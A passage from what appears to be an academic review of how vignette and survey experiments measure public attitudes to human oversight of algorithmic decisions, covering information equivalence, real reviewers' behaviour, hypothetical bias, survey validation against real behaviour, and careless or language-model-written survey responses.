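"Background" here covers only features that human review would not itself change in the real world. A respondent might infer from the officer's check that this is an old-fashioned bank that treats its customers well. The check did not make the bank that way, so the inference violates information equivalence and mixes the bank's reputation into the effect of review. A respondent who expects a delay, however, is anticipating a consequence of review, because checking a file takes time. The same is true of a respondent who expects accuracy or leniency, if officers do correct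 mistakes or make allowances. Such beliefs distort a forecast only when they are wrong, and the objection to the scenarios is mainly that they are too favourable.

Violations of information equivalence are common. In 2015 Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The researchers described the country as either a democracy or not a democracy, then asked about ten background features, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. To rule out consequences of democracy itself, they asked what these features had been like ten years earlier. In the shortest scenario, the two groups' average answers differed on all ten features. People who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mainly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States.

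Researchers could run the same test, known as a placebo test, on Maria's case. They would ask respondents how well the bank had treated its customers before it introduced the officer's check. If the two groups answered differently, the word "officer" would have changed what they believed about the bank.

Correcting the problem is harder than detecting it. Dafoe and colleagues found that telling respondents the situation was general and not about a specific country made no difference. Adding details about military strength, alliances and trade reduced false impressions of those and closely related features, but not of region, wealth or religion. The best results came from a story in which the president either survived or died in an assassination attempt, so that chance determined whether the country was a democracy. In Maria's case, the vignette could say that the bank draws lots to decide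 which rejections an officer checks. Respondents would then have less reason to think that her application had gone to a better bank, although they would still have to guess what the officer does.

Even a lottery can convey unintended information. In another experiment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, respondents read that an employer allocated free childcare places by lottery. Those who won a place in the scenario imagined a somewhat different firm from those who lost, possibly because winning suggested that the firm had many places.

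These violations didn't overturn the main result about war. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the scenario, and the effect was slightly larger in the assassination story. A violation therefore makes the size and cause of an effect uncertain, but the effect itself may well be real.

Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment addressed one of these assumptions by stating each system's error rate, so respondents did not have to infer accuracy from the presence of a human. They still strongly preferred a human decider, so expected accuracy can't easily explain the whole preference. Assumptions about leniency or the employer's character might explain some of it. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), respondents in conjoint experiments often make inferences about features that researchers left out, and most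 researchers do not collect data on these inferences.

### Whether respondents picture a good reviewer

Respondents won't always fill the gaps with flattering details. Dafoe and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people reason from a rough knowledge of which features go together in the real world. If so, someone who has had bad experiences with officials should picture a bad official. The low fairness ratings that Americans gave a police officer with full discretion fit this prediction.

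Yurrita and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on what people assume when a human decides with help from AI. They studied a system that Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property to tourists, some in Amsterdam and others in cities with similar rules. Nineteen judged the decision-maker's ability partly by how much a human took part. Eight thought that civil servants could correct the AI's errors, and one interviewee said, "There has to be someone checking." Thirteen also judged the decision-maker's goodwill by whether a human was involved.

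The researchers then gave each of 223 online participants one of eight versions of a scenario. In the fully automated versions, an AI system evaluates a property that someone has reported, and its output determines whether the owner receives a warning letter. In the versions with a human, the AI only screens the reports, and a civil servant evaluates its output and uses their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. The versions also varied the type of model and the source of its data. Participants first rated the decision-maker's ability, its benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and its integrity (adherence to acceptable principles). They then rated how fair the process was.

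Participants rated the civil servant and AI together higher than the AI alone on all three qualities. Whether a human took part accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in perceived ability, 24 per cent in integrity and 18 per cent in benevolence, although the researchers had not planned the comparison for integrity. Fairness ratings were 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when a human took part.

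Yurrita and colleagues also analysed whether beliefs about the decision-maker could explain this difference in fairness. Perceived ability and perceived integrity could each statistically account for all of it, so the two ratings must overlap. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people may have thought the process fair because the decision-maker seemed able, or thought the decision-maker able because the process seemed fair. Still, the results are what we would expect if respondents approve of human review because they picture a competent and principled reviewer.

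On a scale from −3 to 3, mean benevolence was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, so participants did not picture an especially kind reviewer. They also had some help in imagining a competent one, since they read that the civil servant would use their own judgement. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the objection makes, which is that people tend to credit a human decision-maker with ability and integrity but not with goodwill.

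The large effect contrasts with the null result in Kim's loan case. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's larger role may explain the difference, since the civil servant in the newer study makes every decision. But that study also had a different setting, and its participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before rating fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the civil servant. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot establish how much of the effect came from the wording.

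### The label on the machine

The benefit of human review is measured as the difference between two ratings, so it also depends on how the scenario describes the machine. German respondents read about a "program", the Americans in the policing case about a "computer algorithm", and the job seekers about "AI".

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters what a system is called in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They first asked 397 people to rate the properties of a system described by one of ten terms. The term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18 per cent of the variation in how competent it seemed. But ratings did not differ between the terms when people were asked whether the system would do thirteen tasks better or worse than a human. The researchers suggest that comparing a system directly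 with a human may lead people to treat every term as "not a human".

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues gave 622 people one of two vignettes by Lee, in which either a factory assigns a worker to maintain a machine part or a customer service centre evaluates an employee's calls. The decision-maker was either "a manager" or one of six kinds of machine, including "an algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "a sophisticated statistical model". Overall, respondents rated the algorithm and the statistical model as fairer than artificial intelligence. The label made no difference to a seven-question measure of procedural justice, possibly because its effects on individual questions cancelled out.

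When the task was evaluating an employee, respondents rated the manager as fairer and more trustworthy than the machine, whatever the machine was called. When the task was assigning maintenance work, they didn't rate the machine as significantly less fair than the manager under any label. They trusted the manager significantly more than the machine when it was called an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence or a statistical model, but not when it was called a computer program or a robot. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term could determine whether a researcher confirms or contradicts Lee's results.

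The data don't support a conclusion this strong. With only about 44 readers per version, one gap can be significant and another nonsignificant even when they are almost the same size. Lee found no significant gap in trust for this task using the word "algorithm", whereas Langer and colleagues found one using the same word, so the label can't explain that difference. Their experiment is still a reason not to compare exact effect sizes between a study of "AI" and a study of a "program". The preference for a human evaluator, however, appeared under all six labels.

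### What real reviewers do

Many policies assume a reviewer much like the one respondents seem to imagine. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must understand how the algorithm works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its recommendation.

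Green argues that these conditions are either hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions. People often defer to automated systems, and when they override them, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. However, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, in the United States, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green concludes that most research points to unreliable oversight, but this is not an estimate of how often oversight fails in a typical bank or public office.

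The Polish system for profiling the unemployed shows how far a reviewer's actual role can differ from the formal one. According to GISWatch, which publishes reports on digital rights, job centres used the system from 2014 to 2019. It turned 24 pieces of information about each person into a score and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could apply for. The system was meant to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. Jędrzej Niklas, in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), reports that many clerks nevertheless treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

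All these clerks would fit a scenario in which "an employee makes the final decision". The people they assessed had little power to correct a poor decision. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that jobseekers in Poland and Austria had no right to question or appeal their profile. In Poland, those who refused profiling lost their unemployment status. *How context matters* (2025) traces the clerks' oversight to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. A scenario would have to describe some of these conditions for respondents to distinguish a clerk who defers to the computer from one who uses it critically.

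American judges who use risk scores before trial often deviate from the algorithm rather than simply approving its output. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A respondent who expects a human to be more lenient than an algorithm would be wrong about these courts.

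The Polish and American cases suggest very different override rates, although Niklas gives no figure for how often clerks changed a profile. An override rate alone would not show whether review worked. Suppose an algorithm proposes 1,000 rejections, of which 100 are mistaken. One officer reverses 100 rejections and catches 80 of the mistakes. Another reverses 100 at random and catches about 10. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but the second officer leaves about 90 people wrongly rejected and approves about 90 others who should have been turned down. A very low rate does not prove carelessness either, since an accurate algorithm needs few corrections.

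An experiment with professionals shows that reviewers can override algorithmic decisions often without overriding the right ones. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who, in an earlier stage of the experiment, had added up numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

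Some professionals decided alone, while others received recommendations from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals followed the biased system just as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always accepting its advice. The discriminatory system still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Professionals deciding alone preferred women. With the fair system, this preference disappeared, but bias by nationality remained. Professionals with stronger preferences for a type of applicant acted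 on those preferences more, whether or not they had an AI.

In follow-up interviews with thirteen participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment presented applicants as rows of characteristics on a screen, and the professionals believed they were best at judging qualities that such a table leaves out, so they might do better in a real interview. But they still did not behave like the ideal reviewer, even though they had relevant experience, authority to decide and a financial reason to choose well.

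This evidence supports the claim that real reviewers often lack the qualities respondents credit them with, but it does not support replacing every ideal reviewer in a scenario with one who approves whatever the algorithm decides. Some reviewers defer too much, and others intervene in ways that make the outcome worse.

### What an idealised description can measure

Scenarios that describe careful human review can still be useful, even if few offices yet provide it. If people rate a process as fairer when a competent civil servant evaluates the AI's output and decides, the result shows what they want from human review, which can help a legislator decide what oversight should involve. But the same rating is not evidence that people will accept an officer who spends forty seconds on each file.

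This defence works best when the scenario spells out the reviewer's role. If the scenario only uses a label such as "human decides", respondents may have different ideals in mind, such as fewer mistakes, mercy or someone to talk to. The average then shows that people value something they associate with a human, but a legislator couldn't tell from it which duties to write into the law.

The null result in Kim's case suggests that respondents do not assume their ideal of human review whenever a scenario mentions a human. They can take the limits of review into account when the description makes those limits clear.

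Real applicants, however, often know no more than respondents do. Maria's bank may simply write that a loan officer has reviewed her application. A scenario containing the same sentence gives respondents the same information, and Maria, like them, may accept a nominal check because she imagines a careful officer. Green warns of a similar effect on governments, which may adopt flawed algorithms because human oversight gives them a false sense of security. Responses to an idealised scenario may therefore predict how people react when a bank announces human review, but they give no basis for predicting how people will react once they learn that the officer has forty seconds per file and almost never reverses a rejection.

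## Checking whether imagined stakes can stand in for real ones

Respondents who read an accurate account of the loan officer's work still won't gain or lose a loan themselves. Researchers often describe such studies as having low stakes, which can mean that the case is trivial, for example because Maria wants the money for a holiday and not for a house. It can also mean that respondents have nothing to gain or lose by answering, however much Maria needs the money. A researcher can make the case more serious by rewriting a sentence, but giving respondents something to lose requires a real consequence, such as losing money or a job.

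### How serious the imagined case is

Kern and colleagues suspected, but could not show, that people want a human most when the stakes are high. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues measured how serious respondents found each case. They had 143 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, play a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service. Each student read about one of six services. Three were serious (driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three were more trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).

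For every service, the algorithm succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the experts in 60 per cent. Students drew a card to determine whether the service succeeded, and earned four euros if it did. Choosing the experts therefore cost them 40 cents on average.

Students chose the algorithm, which was the better option, less often in serious cases (51 per cent) than in trivial ones (71 per cent). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting students to think harder about serious cases. For each additional point of seriousness on a scale from 0 to 10, the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by about four percentage points.

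The six services differ in more than seriousness, however. People have long relied on computers for weather forecasts, for example, but few have ridden in a driverless car. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the task constant in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*. They asked 150 students to imagine that they managed a large company and had to base a decision on the advice of either a consultant or a computer program, with success rates again of 60 and 70 per cent. In one version the decision would barely affect the company's profits, while in the other a failure would threaten its survival.

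Seventeen per cent of students chose the consultant when little was at stake, and 31 per cent did when the company might collapse. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Among the 99 business students, the difference was larger (12 against 36 per cent) and clearly significant. Subtracting the business students from the totals leaves 51 others, among whom the difference was reversed: seven of 23 (30 per cent) chose the consultant when little was at stake, and six of 28 (21 per cent) did when a great deal was. These groups are too small to show that other students react differently, but the reversal is a reason to wait for a replication.

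Students earned one euro for a successful decision in both versions, so only the imagined stakes changed. If the effect is real, the seriousness of a scenario can change people's answers even when their own interests stay the same. A study of holiday loans could then underestimate how much people object to fully automated mortgage decisions.

The Wolfsburg students, though, were choosing an adviser or a service provider, not being subjected to a decision, and none of their options combined a human with an algorithm. Filiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Utz, Wolfers and Göritz in which whether respondents imagined making the decision or being affected by it mattered in only one of three scenarios. They also cite a vignette study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova about errors such as wrongly costing someone a job or a loan. The seriousness of the error did not affect how strongly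 respondents wanted the algorithm improved. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and the safest course is to make the imagined case as serious as the real decision.

### Why an answer that costs nothing may mislead

Respondents have nothing to lose, even when the scenario is very serious. The resulting error is called hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined case and what they do in a real one.

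Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, studied this problem because two kinds of research on AI managers disagreed. In vignette studies, people expect an AI manager to reduce their autonomy and their commitment to the job. In case studies of workplaces that already have AI managers, workers are often comfortable with them. These findings are hard to compare because firms introduce AI management where it suits the work, employees who dislike it may leave, and those who fear for their jobs may exaggerate their satisfaction. Dong and colleagues conclude that vignette studies probably overstate negative reactions and case studies positive ones. In their own experiment, online workers reacted much the same to an algorithm as to a human manager.

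Vignette studies may be too negative, partly because people are poor at forecasting their feelings. They overestimate how intense and lasting their emotions will be, and underestimate how well they will adapt. People who imagine themselves in a subordinate position also become more alert to threats and expect more hostility from others.

These errors should make ratings of full automation too low, because respondents imagine a rejection by a machine as more upsetting than it would be. Their effect on ratings of human oversight is less clear. Respondents may overestimate how comforting it would be to know that an officer had read their file, which would make these ratings too high. But they may also dread the officer's judgement, which would lower them. If they dread the machine more than the officer, the benefit of oversight will look larger than it is.

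Two studies that Dong and colleagues cite fit this account. In one, people expected interviews with AI managers to be less fair than interviews with human managers. In the other, people who had gone through simulated interviews found the two about equally fair. Forecasting errors should matter more when respondents choose for themselves, as Wang and colleagues' job seekers did, than when they judge a stranger's case, like Kim's.

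Media coverage may also bias responses. People who have never had an AI manager may rely on what they have read, and Dong and colleagues describe this coverage as mostly negative, with stories of AI managers treating warehouse workers as machines. Such stories should lower ratings of full automation. They may also lower ratings of human oversight, since the scenario still mentions an algorithm, but probably by less if respondents see the human as protection against the abuses they have read about. However, Maria reads the same news, so when she decides whether to apply, her impression of the bank's algorithm may be as second-hand as a respondent's. Media coverage therefore distorts forecasts of how people feel after living with a system more than forecasts of who will apply.

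Third, respondents may answer an easier question than the one they were asked. They may report how they feel now about switching to automated decisions instead of predicting how they would feel after a year of them. Their answers would then express a preference for what is familiar. This preference should lower ratings of full automation most, because it departs furthest from current practice. It should have a smaller effect on ratings of an officer advised by an algorithm, and it may even raise ratings of an appeal to a human, which is a familiar procedure. The wording of a vignette can make the problem worse. Kim's respondents read that the bank's process was "now" fully automated or "now" hybrid, so both versions drew attention to a change.

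Assumptions about appeals may also affect responses. Dong and colleagues surveyed 488 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Those who believed that an AI manager would leave them no way to appeal were less willing to accept an AI manager (a correlation of −0.43). Belief in the AI's competence was only weakly related to acceptance (0.15). Part of the benefit of offering an appeal in a scenario may therefore come from correcting an assumption that automated systems do not allow one.

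All three mechanisms would probably make full automation look worse than it is and so exaggerate the benefit of oversight. But Dong and colleagues drew them from research on other topics and did not measure how much each contributes to ratings of AI. Their work makes an overestimate plausible but does not show how large it is.

### How imagined choices compare with real ones

Researchers outside AI have tested survey experiments by comparing them with behaviour. The most encouraging result comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities let citizens vote on individual applications for naturalisation. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant before voting by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes as a benchmark. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens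 at random from the same municipalities and asked them to judge invented applicants described by nearly the same characteristics, including origin, education and language skills.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of five formats. Some described applicants in a paragraph and others in a table. Each screen showed one or two applicants. Respondents could accept or reject each applicant, except in a forced-choice format, where they had to pick one of two. In a follow-up, students and staff at a university in Zurich also completed the forced-choice format.

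In the table below, the error is the gap in percentage points between a characteristic's effect in the survey and its effect in the real votes, across 21 effects. The correlation is between the rejection rates predicted from the survey and those predicted from the real votes.

| Format | Mean error | Largest error | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
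| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

In the real votes, origin mattered far more than any other characteristic. Applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table with two applicants reproduced this gap almost exactly, but the paragraph about a single applicant showed no statistically significant effect of origin. The single paragraph's mean error was still only four points because most other characteristics hardly mattered in the real votes, so a format can have a small average error and still miss the most important effect.

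Many studies of human oversight, including Kim's loan case, use a single paragraph. That format was also the most like the Swiss leaflets, but resembling the real decision did not make it accurate. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents who saw two applicants paid more attention, since they spent about 60 per cent longer on the task and fewer of them accepted everyone. Having each respondent read about one bank may likewise resemble Maria's situation but measure her reaction poorly. The comparison is imperfect because Swiss respondents worked through ten screens and may have become bored, while Kim's read only one case.

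The forced-choice format, which Wang and colleagues used for hiring systems, reproduced the origin penalty well but exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. The format could similarly have inflated their estimate that a human decider raises the probability of choice by 27 points, but the Swiss figures can't be used to correct it.

No format predicted the overall rejection rate well. Hainmueller and colleagues used the table with two applicants to predict that 21 per cent of the real applicants would be rejected, but 37 per cent were.

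A German study of hiring found almost the reverse. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers who had advertised apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to judge similar applicants in an online survey, and 480 completed it. Employers invited 54 per cent of applicants in the field and 59 per cent in the survey, so the survey's overall rate was nearly right, but it got the effects of applicants' characteristics wrong. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by seven percentage points in the field and made no difference in the survey. Having dropped out of a degree raised the chance by 2.8 points in the field, which was not statistically significant, but lowered it by five points in the survey.

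Employers may have hidden discrimination because it is illegal and socially unacceptable. This would not explain the result for dropping out, which employers can openly consider. Forster and Neugebauer also looked separately at respondents less inclined to give socially desirable answers and at those who took more time over the survey, but neither group's answers came closer to the real decisions.

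In *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* (2025), Justin Pickett disputes that the two experiments were similar enough to compare. He points out that the experiments used different names and photographs, and that the survey included applicants with much better or worse grades than any in the field experiment. Only 310 of the 3,840 descriptions in the survey, or 8 per cent, matched the field applicants on grades, social background and education. The employers had also recently dealt with a similar fictitious applicant.

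Forster and Neugebauer (2025), in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, reply that a survey can never be identical to a real application. Their estimates barely changed when they accounted for the particular names and photographs within the survey, but the different range of grades could still have affected the results. Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth, in *Too Soon to Dismiss*, reanalysed the data and report that the original findings do not hold in every robustness check and vary between occupational fields.

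Pickett's criticism weakens the conclusion that surveys cannot be used at all to study hiring. But it doesn't justify predicting behaviour from scenarios about human oversight, because these usually resemble the real decision much less than Forster and Neugebauer's survey did. If changing the photographs or grades is enough to change an effect, a two-sentence description of a loan officer is unlikely to predict behaviour exactly.

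A review in *BMC Medical Research Methodology*, "When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours", lists 27 factors that may affect how well hypothetical and real decisions agree, several of which bear directly on oversight research. The two tend to agree more when participants resemble the people who face the real decision, when the procedures match, and when the answer has real consequences. They tend to agree less when people have to forecast their emotions, when the scenario leaves more to the imagination, and when the decision involves people's image of themselves as moral.

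The review also reports better agreement when respondents imagine acting themselves than when they judge what someone else should do. Third-person scenarios like Lee's may therefore be a poorer guide to behaviour.

These factors work better as a checklist than as a way to calculate the error. The reviewers drew them from 68 articles of very uneven quality, some of which offered only a hypothesis, and did not grade the evidence. In many of the economic studies, a "real" decision meant only that participants received a small payment.

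The burden a decision places on the person making it may matter too. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* draws on a psychological theory that intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control or face a high personal risk. Forster and Neugebauer similarly suspect that scenarios work better for decisions with little burden, such as forwarding an email, than for more burdensome ones, such as inviting an applicant. This could help explain the Swiss result, since voting on a stranger's citizenship placed little burden on voters. Maria's decision about where to borrow could burden her more. If only one bank will consider her, she may apply there even though she told a researcher that she would refuse an automated decision.

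### Disapproving of a procedure and still choosing it

People's approval of a procedure can differ greatly from their willingness to use it, as research on "experiment aversion" shows. Experiment aversion is a moral objection to testing policies by assigning people to them at random. In earlier vignette studies, people often disapproved of such tests even when they accepted both policies. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, examined whether people would also reject the tests when they had to choose.

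The main case was a German programme that helps low-income households replace inefficient refrigerators. Officials could send every household a letter stressing what it would lose by not taking part, install a reminder in every refrigerator, or assign households at random to one or the other to learn which works better. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39 per cent of respondents chose the random test, but 61 per cent chose it when asked what they would do if the decision were theirs.

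A separate group of 500 people then made the choice for real. The researchers told them that one vote, drawn at random, could determine what happened to 200 actual households. In this group 72 per cent chose the test, as did 67 per cent of a smaller group of policymakers and practitioners.

Chlond and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the gap between moral approval and real choice to the change of question, and about a third to factors such as hypothetical bias. Support rose by 22 points when the question changed and by another 11 when the choice became real, which fits this division. The second increase was not statistically significant. It may also have causes other than the real consequences, because participants in the real version could choose to leave the programme unchanged and might later earn money by predicting how well the policies worked.

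Human oversight is similar in one respect, since respondents may give full automation a low fairness rating and still choose it if it is faster or more accurate. The low rating may accurately reflect what they think is right, and it is misleading only when a researcher uses it to predict what people will do. Asking respondents to make a choice might correct much of this problem without any real money, but we can't tell from the refrigerator study how much it would help in Maria's case. Participants in that study were deciding about other people's households, and they had a clear reason to accept what they disapproved of, because the test would produce useful information.

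### When a bias cancels out

A defender of vignette studies could accept that people misjudge imagined cases and still trust the comparison between versions. If respondents rate every version too low by the same amount, the differences between the ratings will still be correct. Hainmueller and colleagues' results offer some support, because their best format missed the level of rejection by 16 points, while its estimates of effects were off by only two points on average.

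To see when this works, let R be the real share of people who would apply under a procedure, and let b be the error in the share that say they would. The difference measured in the survey is then

(R₁ + b₁) − (R₀ + b₀) = (R₁ − R₀) + (b₁ − b₀)

Here 1 stands for human oversight and 0 for full automation. The error disappears only if b₁ and b₀ are equal.

Suppose 60 per cent of people would really apply to Maria's bank if it were fully automated, and 70 per cent would if an officer decided, so the true effect of the officer is 10 percentage points. The table shows what a survey would find under different hypothetical errors.

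| Error in the survey | Full automation | Officer decides | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Both answers 15 points too low | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| Automation 15 points too low, officer 5 points too low | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| 40 per cent of respondents say yes to everything | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Unequal errors, and 40 per cent say yes to everything | 67% | 79% | 12 |

If the survey answers are too low by the same amount in both conditions, the estimated effect of oversight is correct. If dread of machines lowers the answer for full automation by more, the estimate doubles. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If an officer's decision takes so long that only 58 per cent of people would really apply, compared with 60 per cent under full automation, oversight reduces applications by two points. With the same errors as before, 5 points for the officer and 15 for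 full automation, the survey would show 53 per cent and 45 per cent, so oversight would appear to increase applications by eight points.

Careless answers have the opposite effect, because people who say yes to everything contribute nothing to the difference. If they make up 40 per cent of the sample, only 60 per cent of the true effect remains. Hainmueller and colleagues think this is why the single-applicant formats missed most of the penalty for origin. But in their best format, 56 per cent of respondents accepted every applicant and the effects still matched the real votes closely, so many of these respondents were probably sincere rather than careless.

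In the last row of the table, exaggeration and carelessness nearly cancel out, so the survey comes close to the truth by luck. A match with behaviour in one study is therefore weak evidence that the same format will work elsewhere. A survey can also estimate a rate fairly well and still miss an effect on it, as Forster and Neugebauer's did when it came within five points of the real invitation rate but showed none of the effect of a Turkish name.

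The mechanisms that Dong and colleagues propose mostly concern people's reactions to machines, so b₀ is probably further below zero than b₁. The estimated advantage of a human decider over full automation is therefore the result most likely to be exaggerated. Comparisons between two procedures that both combine a human with an algorithm should be less distorted, because respondents' ideas about machines affect both. Respondents may still picture the two humans differently, for example if one always makes a separate analysis and the other usually follows the algorithm.

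Wang and colleagues' finding that job seekers value human re-review about equally at low and high error rates depends on a more demanding assumption, that the survey exaggerates this value by the same amount at both rates. A constant exaggeration would cancel out of the comparison. But the job seekers lost nothing when the error rate tripled, whereas real applicants would be three times as likely to lose a job they were qualified for. If that risk made real applicants value re-review more, the survey would miss the increase, and people might care about correcting mistakes after all.

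## Checking who answered

Wang and colleagues surveyed job seekers, the people hiring systems judge. Many other researchers survey people who volunteer online for a small fee. These volunteers may differ from the people algorithms judge, and some may skim the scenario or have a language model answer for them. Each problem affects results differently, so each needs a separate check.

### How crowdwork platforms supply respondents

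Lee recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where workers choose their own tasks. Prolific works in much the same way but specialises in research. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, contrast MTurk with KnowledgePanel, an American panel that recruits a probability sample by choosing telephone numbers or addresses at random. KnowledgePanel gives internet access to people who lack it. Survey firms such as Qualtrics use volunteers, as MTurk does, but choose them so that the sample matches the census on characteristics such as age and income.

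Crowdworkers tend to be younger, better educated and more used to working at a computer than the general public. They are also practised at answering surveys, partly because researchers require it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only people with an approval rate above 98 per cent, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all their work. On MTurk, they also required at least 100 accepted tasks. Crowdworkers also differ between platforms. In this study, MTurk participants were younger than those from Prolific and more willing to give advice about technology.

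An employment agency may use an algorithm to assess a 58-year-old warehouse worker who rarely uses a computer, but that worker is unlikely to be on MTurk. This could matter for research on oversight, because *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that age, education and social status help explain how familiar people are with AI and how sceptical they are of it.

### Careless respondents

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of online survey data is junk, depending on the platform. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts with a record of poor answers that other researchers had blamed on bots. When his team showed the respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96 per cent used the Indian English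 name. The team also interviewed some by video, and Litman concluded that they were real people in other countries, often with little English, who answered surveys for the money.

If 5 to 10 per cent of respondents ignore the scenario, the measured effect shrinks by the same share. That reduction is too small to explain why a human overseer made no difference to ratings of Kim's bank.

Researchers usually use attention checks to identify careless respondents, and the timing of these checks matters. If the version with human review is longer, more of its readers might fail a check that comes afterwards. Excluding them would leave two groups that are no longer comparable, which undoes the random assignment. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, avoided this by placing two checks before their experiment and admitting only people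 who passed both. They also matched the remaining sample to the census, but attentive respondents may still react differently from inattentive people of the same age.

### Answers written by language models

Attention checks were designed to catch inattentive people and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to complete surveys. The program gives the model an invented age, education, income and home state, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and types text one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks and could answer comprehension questions about a vignette. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

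Westwood showed that a machine can complete a survey undetected, but acknowledged that nobody has measured precisely how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the article treats three different things as one: a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, a person giving a survey link to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), and an agent keeping its own account on a survey platform and taking part repeatedly without human help. The third would be much harder, because platforms such as Prolific verify devices and track each account's behaviour over time. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the program's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected their reply.

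Evidence that AI agents have already entered a study can be weak. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might be in one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept that the response patterns they relied on are not enough to show this, but they still consider such studies vulnerable.

Three recent attempts to measure the problem reached very different figures:

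| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who apparently used a language model for written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that failed a check for AI agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed tests for AI agents | 6% | about 40% |

Xu and Malkin collected their answers in July and August 2025 from 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They found no agents, but they looked mainly for signs such as pasted text and could not confirm who had written it.

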